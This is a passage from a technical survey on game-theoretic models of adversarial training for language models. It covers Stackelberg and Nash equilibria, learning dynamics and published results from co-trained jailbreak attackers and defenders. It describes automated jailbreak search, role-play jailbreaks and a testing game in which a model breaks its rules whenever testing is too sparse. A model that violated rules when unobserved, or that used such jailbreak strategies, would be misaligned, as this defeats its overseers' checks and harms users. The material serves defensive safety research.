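A prover that commits first does best by revealing nothing. Its loss in each case is −log q, where q is the probability that the verifier says yes. Suppose half of the cases are true. If the messages carry no information, the verifier says yes with probability 1/2 in every case, and the prover's loss is 0.69. If the messages lead the verifier to say yes with probability 0.9 in half the cases and 0.1 in the other half, the prover's average loss rises to 1.20, because −log q rises steeply as q approaches 0. AdvGame's attacker has a similar incentive to make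 harmful and harmless requests look alike.

These results support letting the defender commit first, before it sees the prompts, as a released model does. But the proof makes two demanding assumptions. The policies the verifier can learn must include one that is complete and sound, and the prover must be rewarded for a yes in every case and for nothing else. If long messages also carried a penalty larger than the prover's gain from a yes, the prover would have no reason to send long false proofs. A verifier that accepted such proofs would then lose nothing, and the equilibrium would no longer guarantee soundness.

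In experiments on two algorithmic tasks, the verifiers learned to use honest messages and resist misleading ones, while verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. Anil and colleagues also froze trained verifiers and then optimised the prover's messages directly to convince them, and the verifiers remained reliable. This is a better test than the training score, because attackers also choose their attacks after a model is released.

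### When the order makes no difference to the leader's policy

A defender may not know whether attackers can observe its policy before they attack. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) study when the defender can safely ignore this uncertainty. In a security game, a defender spreads limited resources over several targets, and an attacker chooses one to attack. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the defender's gain can differ from the attacker's loss, so the game need not be zero-sum. Los Angeles International Airport has used a Stackelberg model of this kind to place police checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used one to assign marshals to flights.

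Nash equilibria in security games are interchangeable, as in zero-sum games, which rules out the kind of mismatch seen in the mild-severe game. Korzhyk and colleagues also consider schedules, the groups of targets that one resource can cover together, such as an outbound and a return flight. They show that if a resource that can cover a schedule can also cover any part of it, every strong Stackelberg policy for the defender is also a Nash policy, so the defender can use it whether or not attackers are watching.

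In the testing game, too, the tester's strong Stackelberg policy is the same as its Nash policy, which is to test exactly 1/5 of responses.

Outside such games, committing to a policy that the follower doesn't observe can be expensive. Korzhyk and colleagues give this example, in which the row player is the leader:

| | Column c | Column d |
|---|---|---|
| **Row a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Row b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

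The leader always earns 1 more from row a than from row b, so in the only Nash equilibrium the leader chooses a, the follower chooses c, and the leader earns 1. If the leader commits to choosing a and b with equal probability, the follower is indifferent between c and d. If the tie is broken in the leader's favour, the follower chooses d and the leader earns 2.5. But if the follower never sees the commitment and chooses c as in the Nash equilibrium, the leader earns only 0.5.

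Stackelberg and Nash policies can also differ in security games. In experiments without the condition on schedules, Korzhyk and colleagues found that a Stackelberg policy was almost always a Nash policy when the attacker chose a single target. When the attacker could hit several targets at once, it was not a Nash policy in a relatively large share of games. A public language model is closer to the second case because its many users can try many attacks at once. Because the model's weights are shared, a developer can also rarely protect against only part of a group of attacks.

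The leader also needs to know more than the follower. A defender must know the attacker's rewards to choose a Stackelberg policy, while the attacker only has to observe that policy and best-respond. In a simultaneous game, the attacker would need to know the defender's rewards to predict its policy. For AI developers, the hard part is estimating the rewards of unknown outside attackers.

### Ties that the leader can't break

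The defence of strong tie-breaking assumes that a small change in the defender's policy can always turn the attacker's tie into a strict preference. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) shows that this can be false when the defender's resources are constrained. It also points out that ties are common in practice. An efficient defender doesn't protect any target more than necessary, so it tends to leave several targets equally attractive to the attacker.

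Their example has four targets and one resource. If the defender can divide its coverage freely, it can make the attacker prefer target 2 by covering that target slightly less and the others slightly more. But suppose the resource must follow one of four fixed schedules, some of which cover several targets together. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender uses each of the first three schedules a third of the time. The attacker is indifferent and attacks target 2, which gives the defender a payoff of −1/3. No nearby policy makes the attacker strictly prefer target 2, because every small change makes another target more attractive. The best outcome the defender can induce with a small change gives it about −2/3.

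The defender can do better by dividing its time almost equally between the first and fourth schedules, which makes the attacker strictly prefer target 1 and gives the defender a payoff of about −1/2. The strong equilibrium therefore overstates the defender's payoff and gives the wrong policy.

Guo and colleagues propose an alternative, the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium. They define a policy's utility guarantee as the best worst-case payoff the leader can approach through arbitrarily small changes to the policy, when the follower breaks ties against the leader. An inducible equilibrium uses the policy with the highest guarantee. It always exists, unlike a weak equilibrium, and computing one reduces to computing strong equilibria. A strong equilibrium's guarantee can be arbitrarily worse than an inducible equilibrium's.

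A budget limit creates the same problem in the testing game. Suppose the tester can check at most one response in five. In the strong equilibrium, the tester checks at that rate, the model always complies, and the tester's payoff is −0.2. But the tester can't raise the rate to break the tie, and at any lower rate the model always violates. The most the tester can guarantee itself is −8.6. A developer relying on the strong equilibrium might conclude that the testing budget was just sufficient, when a slightly larger one would prevent almost all of the loss.

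### Defender-led models of attacks on AI systems

Recent models of attacks on language models make the defender the leader, but they differ in what the defender commits to. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, which Han and Zhu revised in March 2026, has the defender lead in each turn of a conversation. The defender commits only to its current response, not to how it would respond to later prompts, so leading here means speaking first. The payoffs are also exact opposites, so the defender would gain nothing by committing to its whole policy in advance. Blocking everything is optimal, as in other games that don't reward helpfulness.

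The model is more useful for showing why a defender should look ahead. If the defender deflects a harmful role-play request with a safety tip, the attacker may use the tip to write a follow-up that works. Han and Zhu therefore built a defence, the Purple Agent, that simulates possible follow-ups. It keeps a list of prompts that have produced jailbreaks, either in the conversation or in simulation, and blocks any new prompt whose meaning is very close to one on the list.

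They tested it against an automated attacker that builds a tree of prompts and concentrates on the most promising branches. The table gives the average number of successful jailbreaks in 100 rounds, over five runs on each of four older models.

| Model | Without the Purple Agent | With the Purple Agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 31.0 | 18.0 |
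| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.0 | 23.4 |

The defence helped on every model, but many attacks still succeeded. Han and Zhu infer from how few prompts it blocked that it is precise, but a test on harmless prompts would be stronger evidence.

They describe the target of this defence as a local ε-equilibrium, in which the current prompt fails and similar prompts have an average success rate of at most ε. This condition is weaker than an ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium because it limits the attacker's average gain rather than the largest gain. With ε = 0.01, one in every hundred similar prompts could still succeed every time. The Purple Agent also updates its list after each successful jailbreak, so over the longer contest it both leads and adapts to the attacker.

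The investment game of Majumdar and Chavan is closer to a standard Stackelberg game. The defender first commits to two rates: m, at which it finds vulnerabilities before attackers do, and μ, at which it repairs a system after a successful attack. The attacker sees both and chooses its search effort a. If each unit of effort finds vulnerabilities at rate r, the attacker wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m). It then gains v per unit of time until the repair, which takes 1/μ on average. With a cost of c per unit of effort, its expected payoff is

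(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

The attacker's first small amount of effort has a net return of vr/(mμ) − c per unit, and further effort returns less. The attacker therefore makes no effort if mμ is at least vr/c. The defender can reach this threshold by finding vulnerabilities faster, repairing them faster or both. The attacker always has exactly one best response, so the defender doesn't need to assume how the attacker would break ties.

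The game is general-sum because each side has costs that are not gains for the other, so the defender may prefer not to deter the attacker even when it could. In one numerical example, both rates start at 1, the deterrence threshold is 4, and the defender loses 8 per unit of time while the system is compromised. Raising m costs 1.5 per unit and raising μ costs 2 per unit.

| Defender's policy | Spending | Expected loss from attacks | Total cost | Chance of compromise |
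|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra investment | 0 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Cheapest deterrence | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 | 0% |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 | 33% |

The equilibrium leaves the defender 0.40 better off than deterrence does, with a one-in-three chance of compromise. If repair took slightly fewer resources, the defender would put more into repair and less into discovery. Compromises would then be shorter but just as likely.

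The loss of 8 includes only harm to the defender. If an attack also harmed other people and the defender had to count that harm, the defender's loss per unit of time might rise to 12. Deterrence would then be optimal, even with the attacker, costs and order of commitment unchanged.

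## Where learning ends up

A game can have a safe equilibrium that training never reaches. A developer training a single model can track one objective that improves during training. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that two models learning against each other generally share no such objective, so a step that helps one can undo the other's progress. Where training ends therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the rewards.

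### Regret and average play

Theorists often judge a learning rule by its regret, which is the extra reward a player would have earned by using the best single action in every round, with the other player's actions unchanged. If a_t is the player's action in round t and o_t is the opponent's, the regret after T rounds is

Reg(T) = max_a Σ_t [u(a, o_t) − u(a_t, o_t)].

A rule has no regret if Reg(T)/T falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the opponent does. Exponential weights has no regret when its learning rate is suitable. It keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and applies the logit formula to the totals.

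When both players use no-regret rules, their average play, meaning how often each pair of actions has occurred, approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution determines both players' actions, and neither player would gain by switching in advance to one fixed action. Convergence follows from the definitions, because Reg(T)/T is exactly what a player would gain by switching from the average play to its best fixed action. If that gain disappears for both players, the average play meets the equilibrium definition in the limit.

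Refusing everything is a fixed policy that earns the defender at least 0, so a no-regret defender also earns at least 0 on average in the long run, whatever the attacker's rewards are. If the defender's payoff measures safety, the defender is therefore safe on path, averaged over all of training. But good rounds can offset bad ones in this average, and prompts that the attacker avoids don't count toward it. In the two-prompt game with the penalty on B, the coarse correlated equilibria are the same as the Nash equilibria, so the defender may still answer B unsafely with any probability.

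Zero-sum games allow a stronger conclusion. Let z be a coarse correlated equilibrium, and let z_A and z_D be the attacker's and defender's average policies. Then

max_a U_A(a, z_D) + max_d U_D(z_A, d) ≤ U_A(z) + U_D(z) = 0.

If the players used z_A and z_D independently, their payoffs would also add up to 0. Neither could then gain by switching policies, so the two average policies form a Nash equilibrium. In a general-sum game, the payoffs under z can add up to more than the payoffs under the separate average policies, so the argument fails.

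Even in a zero-sum game, a developer usually releases one saved version of the model, called a checkpoint, rather than an average over training. Suppose the defender can guard only one of two weaknesses. If the players best-respond in turn, the attacker hits the unguarded weakness, the defender moves its guard there, the attacker switches to the other, and the cycle repeats. On average the defender guards each weakness half the time, which is its equilibrium policy, but every checkpoint leaves one weakness open, and an outsider who studies that checkpoint will always succeed. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* warns that the last checkpoint of a zero-sum run can be the worst one. To use the average policy, the developer would have to save many checkpoints and draw one at random for each conversation.

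### Bad policies that cause no regret

A coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that no sensible player would choose. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) constructs a family of games in which this happens. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) gives a version with the payoffs below. The game is symmetric, so the table lists only the row player's payoffs.

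| | X | Flawed X | Y | Flawed Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Flawed X** | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| **Y** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Flawed Y** | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each flawed action earns 1/3 less than its sound version, whatever the other player does, so the sound version strictly dominates it. If both players choose flawed X in half of the rounds and flawed Y in the other half, and always match, each earns 2/3 per round. A player that had always chosen sound X would have earned 1 in half of the rounds and 0 in the rest, for an average of 1/2. Always choosing sound Y would have earned the same, and always choosing either flawed action would have earned less. Both players therefore have a regret of −1/6 per round, even though they never choose a sound action.

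In safety training, X and Y could be two ways of responding, each suited to a different kind of attack, and the flaw could be a dangerous habit that lowers the defender's payoff by 1/3 every time. Regret compares the defender only with fixed policies, each of which suits only half of the attacks. A defender that matches its response to each attack can therefore beat every fixed policy without dropping the habit. A stricter test, which replaces flawed X with X and flawed Y with Y wherever they occur, would show that the defender could gain 1/3 per round.

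Low regret is therefore weak evidence that training has removed an unsafe policy, even one that does worse than some alternative against every attack. But common learning rules do better than the definition requires. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a large class of no-regret rules eventually stop playing strictly dominated actions. Boone and Mertikopoulos add that players who learn and randomise separately can't keep their choices perfectly matched, so this pattern, which depends on such matching, could not be the end state of the rules they study.

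### Alternating best responses that never settle

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every equilibrium is robust but standard adversarial training never reaches one. The defender is a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of an input's features to predict whether its label y is +1 or −1. Feature i has an average value of yμ_i, so it carries some information about the label. The attacker can shift every feature by up to ε, and its reward is the classifier's loss. A feature is non-robust if |μ_i| is at most ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse the information in it.

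In one of their experiments, the non-robust features have μ = 0.01 and the attacker can shift them by ε = 0.02. If the players best-respond in turn, training proceeds as follows:

1. The classifier gives a non-robust feature a positive weight. The attacker shifts the feature by 0.02 against the label, so its average becomes −0.01y.
2. The classifier trains on the attacked data, where the feature now points the wrong way, and learns a negative weight.
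3. The attacker reverses its shift. The feature's average becomes 0.03y, and the classifier learns a positive weight again.

Balcan and colleagues prove that if there are enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier's weights never converge.

At equilibrium, the attacker can shift each non-robust feature by exactly 0.01, so that it carries no information, and the classifier gives it a weight of zero. Every equilibrium must have zero weight on these features. If a weight were positive, the attacker would shift that feature by the full 0.02 wherever this increased the loss. The classifier could then reduce its loss by ignoring the feature, which is impossible at an equilibrium. The full proof also covers inputs on which the attacker is indifferent, and shows that all equilibria have the same classifier.

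The experiment used one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 non-robust ones. Alternating training produced a classifier that was 100% accurate on ordinary data and 0% accurate under attack. Balcan and colleagues trained a second classifier directly on its worst-case loss, using a formula for the strongest attack on any set of weights. This one was 70% accurate with or without an attack.

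A similar gap appeared on images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 20% with alternating training and 80% with worst-case training. Training the classifier longer on each round's attacks made the alternating method worse. With one gradient step per round, the two methods did about equally well, but a second step lowered the alternating method's accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

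This game is zero-sum and all its equilibria are robust, so the learning rule alone causes the failure. The same cycle won't necessarily appear in language models, because they aren't linear and an attacker that writes prompts has different options from one that shifts numbers. But a proof that every equilibrium is safe can't rule the cycle out.

### Equilibria that attract learning

Knowing which equilibria are stable and attracting helps predict the final policies. Learning that starts near such an equilibrium stays near it and moves closer. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, identify these equilibria for a family of learning rules called follow the regularised leader, which includes exponential weights. Under these rules, each player keeps a score for every action, adds what that action would have earned, and converts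 the scores into probabilities. A smoothing term, the regulariser, keeps the player from switching straight to the action with the highest score.

They prove that, in all but exceptional games, only strict Nash equilibria are stable and attracting under these rules in continuous time. In a strict equilibrium, each player has exactly one best response, so neither randomises.

The proof that an equilibrium cannot be attracting if players use all their actions in it relies on volume. As the players learn, a small region of possible scores can stretch and bend, but its volume stays the same because each player's scores change at a rate that depends on the other player's policy, not the player's own. An attracting equilibrium would draw the whole region towards one point, which would reduce its volume.

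*Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) extends the result to learning in separate rounds with noisy rewards. The result holds even if players see only the reward for the action they took. This setting is closer to language model training, which scores only the prompts and responses it samples.

Both pure equilibria of the mild-severe game are strict, so learning that starts close enough to either one converges to it, including the one with mild prompts and a fragile defender. The starting policies determine which one training reaches. For players that both learn by exponential weights in small steps, the table gives the initial probability of being fragile that the defender must exceed for training to end at the fragile equilibrium.

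| Mild prompts at the start | Threshold if both learn equally fast | Threshold if the attacker learns four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 68% |
| 90% | 22% | 35% |

The fragile equilibrium is much easier to reach when the attacker starts with mostly mild prompts. The players' relative learning speeds also matter. If the attacker starts with 90% mild prompts and the defender starts out fragile 30% of the time, training ends at the fragile equilibrium when both learn equally fast, but at the robust one when the attacker learns four times as fast. Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance depends on these factors.

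### What happens to the answer to B

The two-prompt game with the penalty has no strict equilibrium. The attacker's only best response is to send A, so the defender does equally well however it would answer B. For such cases, Boone and Mertikopoulos study which sets of actions attract learning. They prove that a set formed by choosing some actions for each player is stable and attracting exactly when it is closed under better replies, meaning that any player would lose reward by switching to an action outside it. The result holds for exponential weights and many related rules, with full or partial information about rewards.

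In the two-prompt game, the smallest such set contains one attacker action, sending A, and two defender policies. One policy refuses both prompts, and the other refuses A but answers B unsafely. The attacker would lose at least 1 by sending B, and the defender would lose 1 by answering A. The set can't be smaller, because the defender loses nothing by switching between its two policies. The theorem therefore predicts that training can settle on the attacker sending A and the defender refusing it, without settling how the defender responds to B.

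We can also calculate how much the defender learns about B before the attacker abandons it. Suppose both players learn by exponential weights at the same speed. The attacker starts by sending A and B equally often, and the defender starts by answering each unsafely 90% of the time. The attacker always earns over 1 less from B than from A, so the probability that it sends B falls quickly, and the sum of that probability over all of training is less than log 2, or about 0.69. The defender's odds of answering B unsafely can therefore fall by at most half, from 9 to 4.5. Even after unlimited training, it would answer B unsafely at least 82% of the time, while its rate of unsafe answers to A would go to zero. If the attacker learned ten times more slowly, the defender's final rate of unsafe answers to B would be 22% or less.

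Once the attacker stops sending B, the defender gets no gradient from B, so a language model's response to B changes only through drift or through what the model learns about A. Suppose training lowers unsafe answers to A from 90% to 1%, and the log-odds of an unsafe answer to B fall by half as much as those for A. The rate for B then falls to about 23%. If the change doesn't carry over at all, the rate stays at 90%. Both results are equilibria, so a developer can't use the equilibrium concept to predict which one will happen.

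### Recent results on the final policies

Researchers have increasingly studied last-iterate convergence, in which the policies themselves approach an equilibrium, not only their averages. Most of this work concerns zero-sum games, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026). Some successful methods are optimistic, which means they predict the next payoff by adding the latest change to the latest payoff. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) studies harmonic games, a class built around conflicting interests that isn't limited to zero-sum games. The linear rate in its title means that the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

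So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, address general-sum games more broadly. In each round, their players move a small step towards a smoothed best response, such as the one given by the logit formula. Players that start close enough to a mixed equilibrium converge to it if it meets a condition So and Ma call local uniform stability. The error after T rounds is of order 1/√T. This doesn't contradict Flokas and colleagues, because uniform stability requires only that nearby play stays near the equilibrium. So and Ma use smoothing and small steps to make nearby play converge to it.

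Such an equilibrium is also provably Pareto optimal in a limited sense. If we subtract the parts of each player's payoff that its own choices can't affect, no nearby change makes every player better off. Learning moves away from the mixed equilibrium of the mild-severe game, which fails this test because both players gain if the attacker sends more mild prompts and the defender becomes more fragile.

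The mixed equilibrium of the testing game meets this condition. When the tester gains by testing more, the model gains by violating less, so each player keeps adjusting to the other without both being pushed away from the equilibrium. Learning can therefore converge to a model that violates its rules one time in eight. Pareto optimality here concerns only the players' rewards, so it doesn't protect the people who receive the model's responses.

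### Limits on any general guarantee

No known learning method reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied uncoupled learning, in which each player's rule ignores the other's payoffs, and proved that no uncoupled rule of the kind they studied leads to a Nash equilibrium in all games. Even for two players, a fast method for computing a Nash equilibrium in every game exists only if P = PPAD, which would give fast algorithms for a large class of problems that researchers believe to be hard.

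Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, prove that in some games no learning rule can carry every starting point smoothly to a Nash equilibrium, however much computing time it has. Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibria form a six-sided loop. Such a rule would have to shrink the space of all policy pairs, which has no hole, onto a loop that surrounds one, and that is impossible. A related result covers approximate equilibria and still holds after small changes to the payoffs. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, it applies to approximations of up to about 0.09.

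The theorem covers only deterministic rules that depend solely on the current policies. Language model training samples prompts and responses at random, and its optimisers usually rely on past gradients, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Milionis and colleagues note that some random rules converge to approximate equilibria.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, also point out that the main proof relies on an exceptional game, in which payoffs coincide exactly, and on a demanding definition of convergence. In non-exceptional games, some rules always converge. One moves the players in a straight line towards a chosen equilibrium, but it has to compute that equilibrium before it can take a single step. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if every step of a rule is easy to compute and the rule converges in every game, then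 P = PPAD. They prove this for their straight-line rule, but the general conjecture is open.

These limits apply to methods that must work for all games, so a particular training game may be easier. But even a method that always found a Nash equilibrium would not guarantee safety, since it could stop at an unsafe equilibrium in the two-prompt game.

### Gradients that anticipate the other player

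In ordinary gradient training, each player treats the other's current policy as fixed. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies leaders that instead take the follower's reaction into account. Huang and colleagues use this approach to train their robust agents. If θ stands for the leader's parameters, ψ for the follower's, and ψ*(θ) for the follower's best response, the leader follows the gradient

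dU_L/dθ = ∂U_L/∂θ + (dψ*/dθ) ∂U_L/∂ψ.

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second measures how the follower will adapt and how that will affect the leader. The follower's reaction can be calculated from the second derivatives of its own payoff:

dψ*/dθ = (∂²U_F/∂θ∂ψ)(−∂²U_F/∂ψ²)⁻¹.

This method aims for a local Stackelberg equilibrium, where the follower's gradient is zero and no small change in the leader's policy would help the leader once the follower has adapted. A better policy may exist further away.

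The testing game shows how much the second term can matter. Suppose the tester leads with a test rate of 25% and the model follows the logit formula with precision 10. The model then violates its rules 7.6% of the time. If the tester treats this violation rate as fixed, its gradient is −0.39, so it reduces testing. But less testing would lead to more violations, and accounting for this adds 28.0 to the gradient, for a total of about 27.7. The tester then increases testing until it reaches its best rate as leader, about 32%, as before.

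Balcan and colleagues also accounted for the attacker's best response when they trained their classifier on its worst-case loss. They could do this easily because they had a formula for the strongest attack on a linear classifier. For a large model, the second derivatives are a serious obstacle, since a full table of them for 8 billion parameters would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Huang and colleagues mention approximations that reduce the computation, but leave the more efficient methods to future work. They also add a stabilising term to the second derivatives, and as this term grows, the leader's update approaches the ordinary gradient.

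Even with this gradient, a defender that anticipates only the penalised attacker has no reason to refuse B.

### Which learning rules the published methods resemble

None of the main training methods exactly matches a rule with a convergence theorem, but each resembles one.

| Method | How the players update | Closest learning rule |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | In turn, with the other player frozen | Alternating partial best responses |
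| Liu and colleagues' system | Together, in one shared model | Simultaneous gradient steps |
| AdvGame | Together, on text from averaged models | Smoothed responses to recent opponents |
| GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 | The defender trains on attacks from an already trained attacker | Best response to a committed attacker |

Wen and colleagues describe MAGIC's alternating turns as simulating best-response dynamics, the kind of process that cycles in the linear classifier game. MAGIC's turns are short, so neither model fully reaches a best response. In the experiments of Balcan and colleagues, shorter turns did much less damage. Wen and colleagues also assume for simplicity that the subgame-perfect equilibrium is unique, but uniqueness wouldn't establish that alternating turns converge to that equilibrium.

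Liu and colleagues update both roles at the same time, which avoids jumping from one best response to the next. Simultaneous gradient steps can still circle an equilibrium or move away from it. The theorems on regret and strict equilibria also assume that each player can change its policy without changing the other's, which isn't true when both players share a model.

Paulus and colleagues argue that alternating training is inefficient and potentially unstable, so their method, AdvGame, updates two separate models at the same time. Both models generate their training text from running averages of their weights, so neither has to respond to every sudden change in the other. This loosely resembles fictitious play, a rule from the 1950s in which each player best-responds to the other's average past play. But averaging weights isn't the same as averaging policies, and early versions soon count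 for little in AdvGame's average.

Fictitious play also isn't guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium in every game. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk discuss a game devised by Lloyd Shapley with three actions per player and a single equilibrium. From almost every starting point, continuous-time fictitious play approaches a six-sided cycle instead of that equilibrium.

There is better reason to expect convergence in AdvGame because of its KL penalty. Under the assumptions of the uniqueness argument, the defender can settle first and the attacker can then adapt to it, so the two don't keep reacting to each other. A mixed policy can also be stable because the penalty stays in force throughout training, whereas the regulariser in exponential weights has less effect as the scores grow. The earlier caveats about ambiguous and rare prompts still apply.

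OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, an attacker it had already trained against other defenders. If the attacker's policy stays fixed, the defender has a single objective to optimise, and the two cannot cycle. But the result need not be an equilibrium, because the attacker might gain by adapting to the new defender. A developer can check this by freezing the finished defender, training the attacker against it, and measuring how much the attacker's success rate rises.

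## What experiments with co-trained attackers and defenders show

Training a new attacker against the finished defender is the most direct test of whether adversarial training has reached a safe equilibrium. Published studies mostly use tests that take less compute. In these tests, co-training makes models much harder to attack, but the resulting defenders are still far from the equilibria in the theorems.

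### How to test a finished defender

To judge safety, a developer should calculate the attacker's exploitability, or possible gain from a best response, counting only whether an attack succeeds and leaving out the penalties from training. Let W(π_A, π_D) be the probability that attacker π_A gets an unsafe response from defender π_D. If π_A is the attacker from training, its exploitability is

max over π_A′ of W(π_A′, π_D) − W(π_A, π_D).

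The maximum covers every possible attacker, so nobody can compute it exactly for a language model. A tester can only search for attackers that succeed more often than π_A, and each one gives a lower bound on the maximum.

In the two-prompt game, the defender that refuses A but answers B unsafely 30% of the time has an exploitability of 0.3 if the attacker from training sends only A. A new attacker would reveal all of this if it learned to send B but none of it if it never tried B, so a failed search doesn't prove that the defender is safe.

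For the other attackers, a developer can train a new one against the frozen defender, take attackers from other training runs (cross-play), or use held-out attacks, meaning prompts or attack methods that played no part in training. A new attacker should come closest to a best response because it adapts to this defender. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to a finished defence defeat most published defences.

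Cross-play tests the attacker from one training run against the defender from another. If the game is zero-sum and both runs reached equilibrium, every attacker should do equally well against every defender, because equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable. Suppose two runs each end with a 5% attack success rate, but the first attacker succeeds 30% of the time against the second defender. In a zero-sum game, the second attacker could then gain at least 25 percentage points by copying the first, so the second pair was not in equilibrium. In a general-sum game, the two runs may instead have reached different equilibria, like the fragile and robust ones in the mild-severe game. In both cases, 30% is a better guide than 5% to how safe the second defender is.

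### Why resisting the training attacker is weak evidence

A defender with a lower failure rate in training can be more vulnerable to new attacks. Liu and colleagues compared their system, Self-RedTeam, with a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks. In training, the fixed-attack defender quickly became almost perfectly harmless and made better decisions about when to refuse. But 50.5% of held-out jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak dataset succeeded against its 14-billion-parameter version, compared with 37.2% against Self-RedTeam.

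A learning attacker can also end up testing the defender on only a narrow range of attacks. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker for 24 rounds, rewarding it only for success. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and after every second round the defender trained on some of the successful ones. By the end, the variety in meaning among attacks for the same request had fallen to 55% of its initial level, and between 83% and 88% of the attacks in the last four rounds began with the same four words.

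Attacks lost variety sooner when the defender was frozen. After 12 rounds, variety had fallen to 50% of its initial level with a frozen defender and 89% with a learning one, though the two were almost equal after 24 rounds. From the first round, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general, which suggests that rewarding only success pushes the attacker towards this narrower group. Tava ran each condition only once, so the exact timing may differ in another run.

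The defender in this experiment didn't learn to resist even the narrow set of attacks. It reached 100% accuracy on its training examples, but between 57% and 65% of new attacks succeeded in the last four rounds. Each defender update lasted only about 12 steps, so longer training might have worked better.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that their attacker settled on a few ways of framing requests. They suggest this may explain why their defender did worse on DAN, a set of role-play jailbreaks unlike the attacks in training. Wallace and colleagues often saw the same narrowing when they trained an attacker with a single defender. When they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one model didn't always work on the others, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

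Sampling more attacks from the same attacker can't solve this problem. If 6,000 independent attacks all fail, a developer can be 95% confident that this attacker's success rate is below 0.05%, but that doesn't limit how often a different attacker could succeed.

### Results on fixed sets of prompts

Five of the studies trained the same model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded before and after training. HarmBench here consists mainly of harmful requests with ready-made jailbreaks.

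| Study | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 27.8% → 16.1% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 23.4% → 15.6% | 89.7% → 75.6% | 61.3% → 38.3% |
| Wen and colleagues | 36.3% → 5.5% | 70.1% → 19.8% | 32.7% → 4.3% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 31.6% → 4.7% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 18.8% → 4.7% | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% |

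Every method helped on every set, but the table isn't a reliable way to rank them. The untrained model is the same in every row, yet its failure rate on HarmBench ranges from 18.8% to 36.3% because the studies used different judges and test settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the figures for AdvGame and Self-RedTeam from Paulus and colleagues and measured their own defender separately, so their comparison has the same weakness.

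Liu and colleagues trained five models and tested them on 14 benchmarks, including three methods that generate new attacks. They report cuts in attack success of up to 95%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate on direct harmful requests from one benchmark fell by that much, from 6.3% to 0.3%. Disguised requests were harder to stop. The same model still failed on 21.4% of those in WildJailbreak, down from 67.5%. The four models that already had safety training improved by an average of 33% to 45% across the harmful-request measures.

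These gains mean little without tests on harmless requests. Liu and colleagues also tested a rival defence, LLM-LAT, which almost eliminated harmful responses from Llama 3.1 8B but reduced the share of harmless test prompts the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. With Self-RedTeam, the model answered about 95%.

Some of these studies also tested whether the attacker needs to learn during training. When Paulus and colleagues trained the attacker only to use the correct format, their Qwen defender's failure rate rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak and from 10.3% to 15.0% on DAN. By contrast, when Wen and colleagues froze their attacker, the defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak fell from 19.8% to 12.7%, but the share of harmless prompts it answered also fell, from 94.5% to 81.2%. In their system, a learning attacker seems to have improved usefulness more than safety.

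The attacker's strength mattered too. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their defender against attackers with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger attacker reduced failures on WildJailbreak from 31.7% to 21.2%, but compliance with the dataset's harmless prompts also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%.

Across three training runs with different random seeds, failures on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. When the attacker had no separate training beforehand, the average was 32.1% and the standard deviation was 16.9 percentage points. Cross-play between such runs could help show whether they had reached different equilibria or some had learned less.

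### Attacks that search for weaknesses

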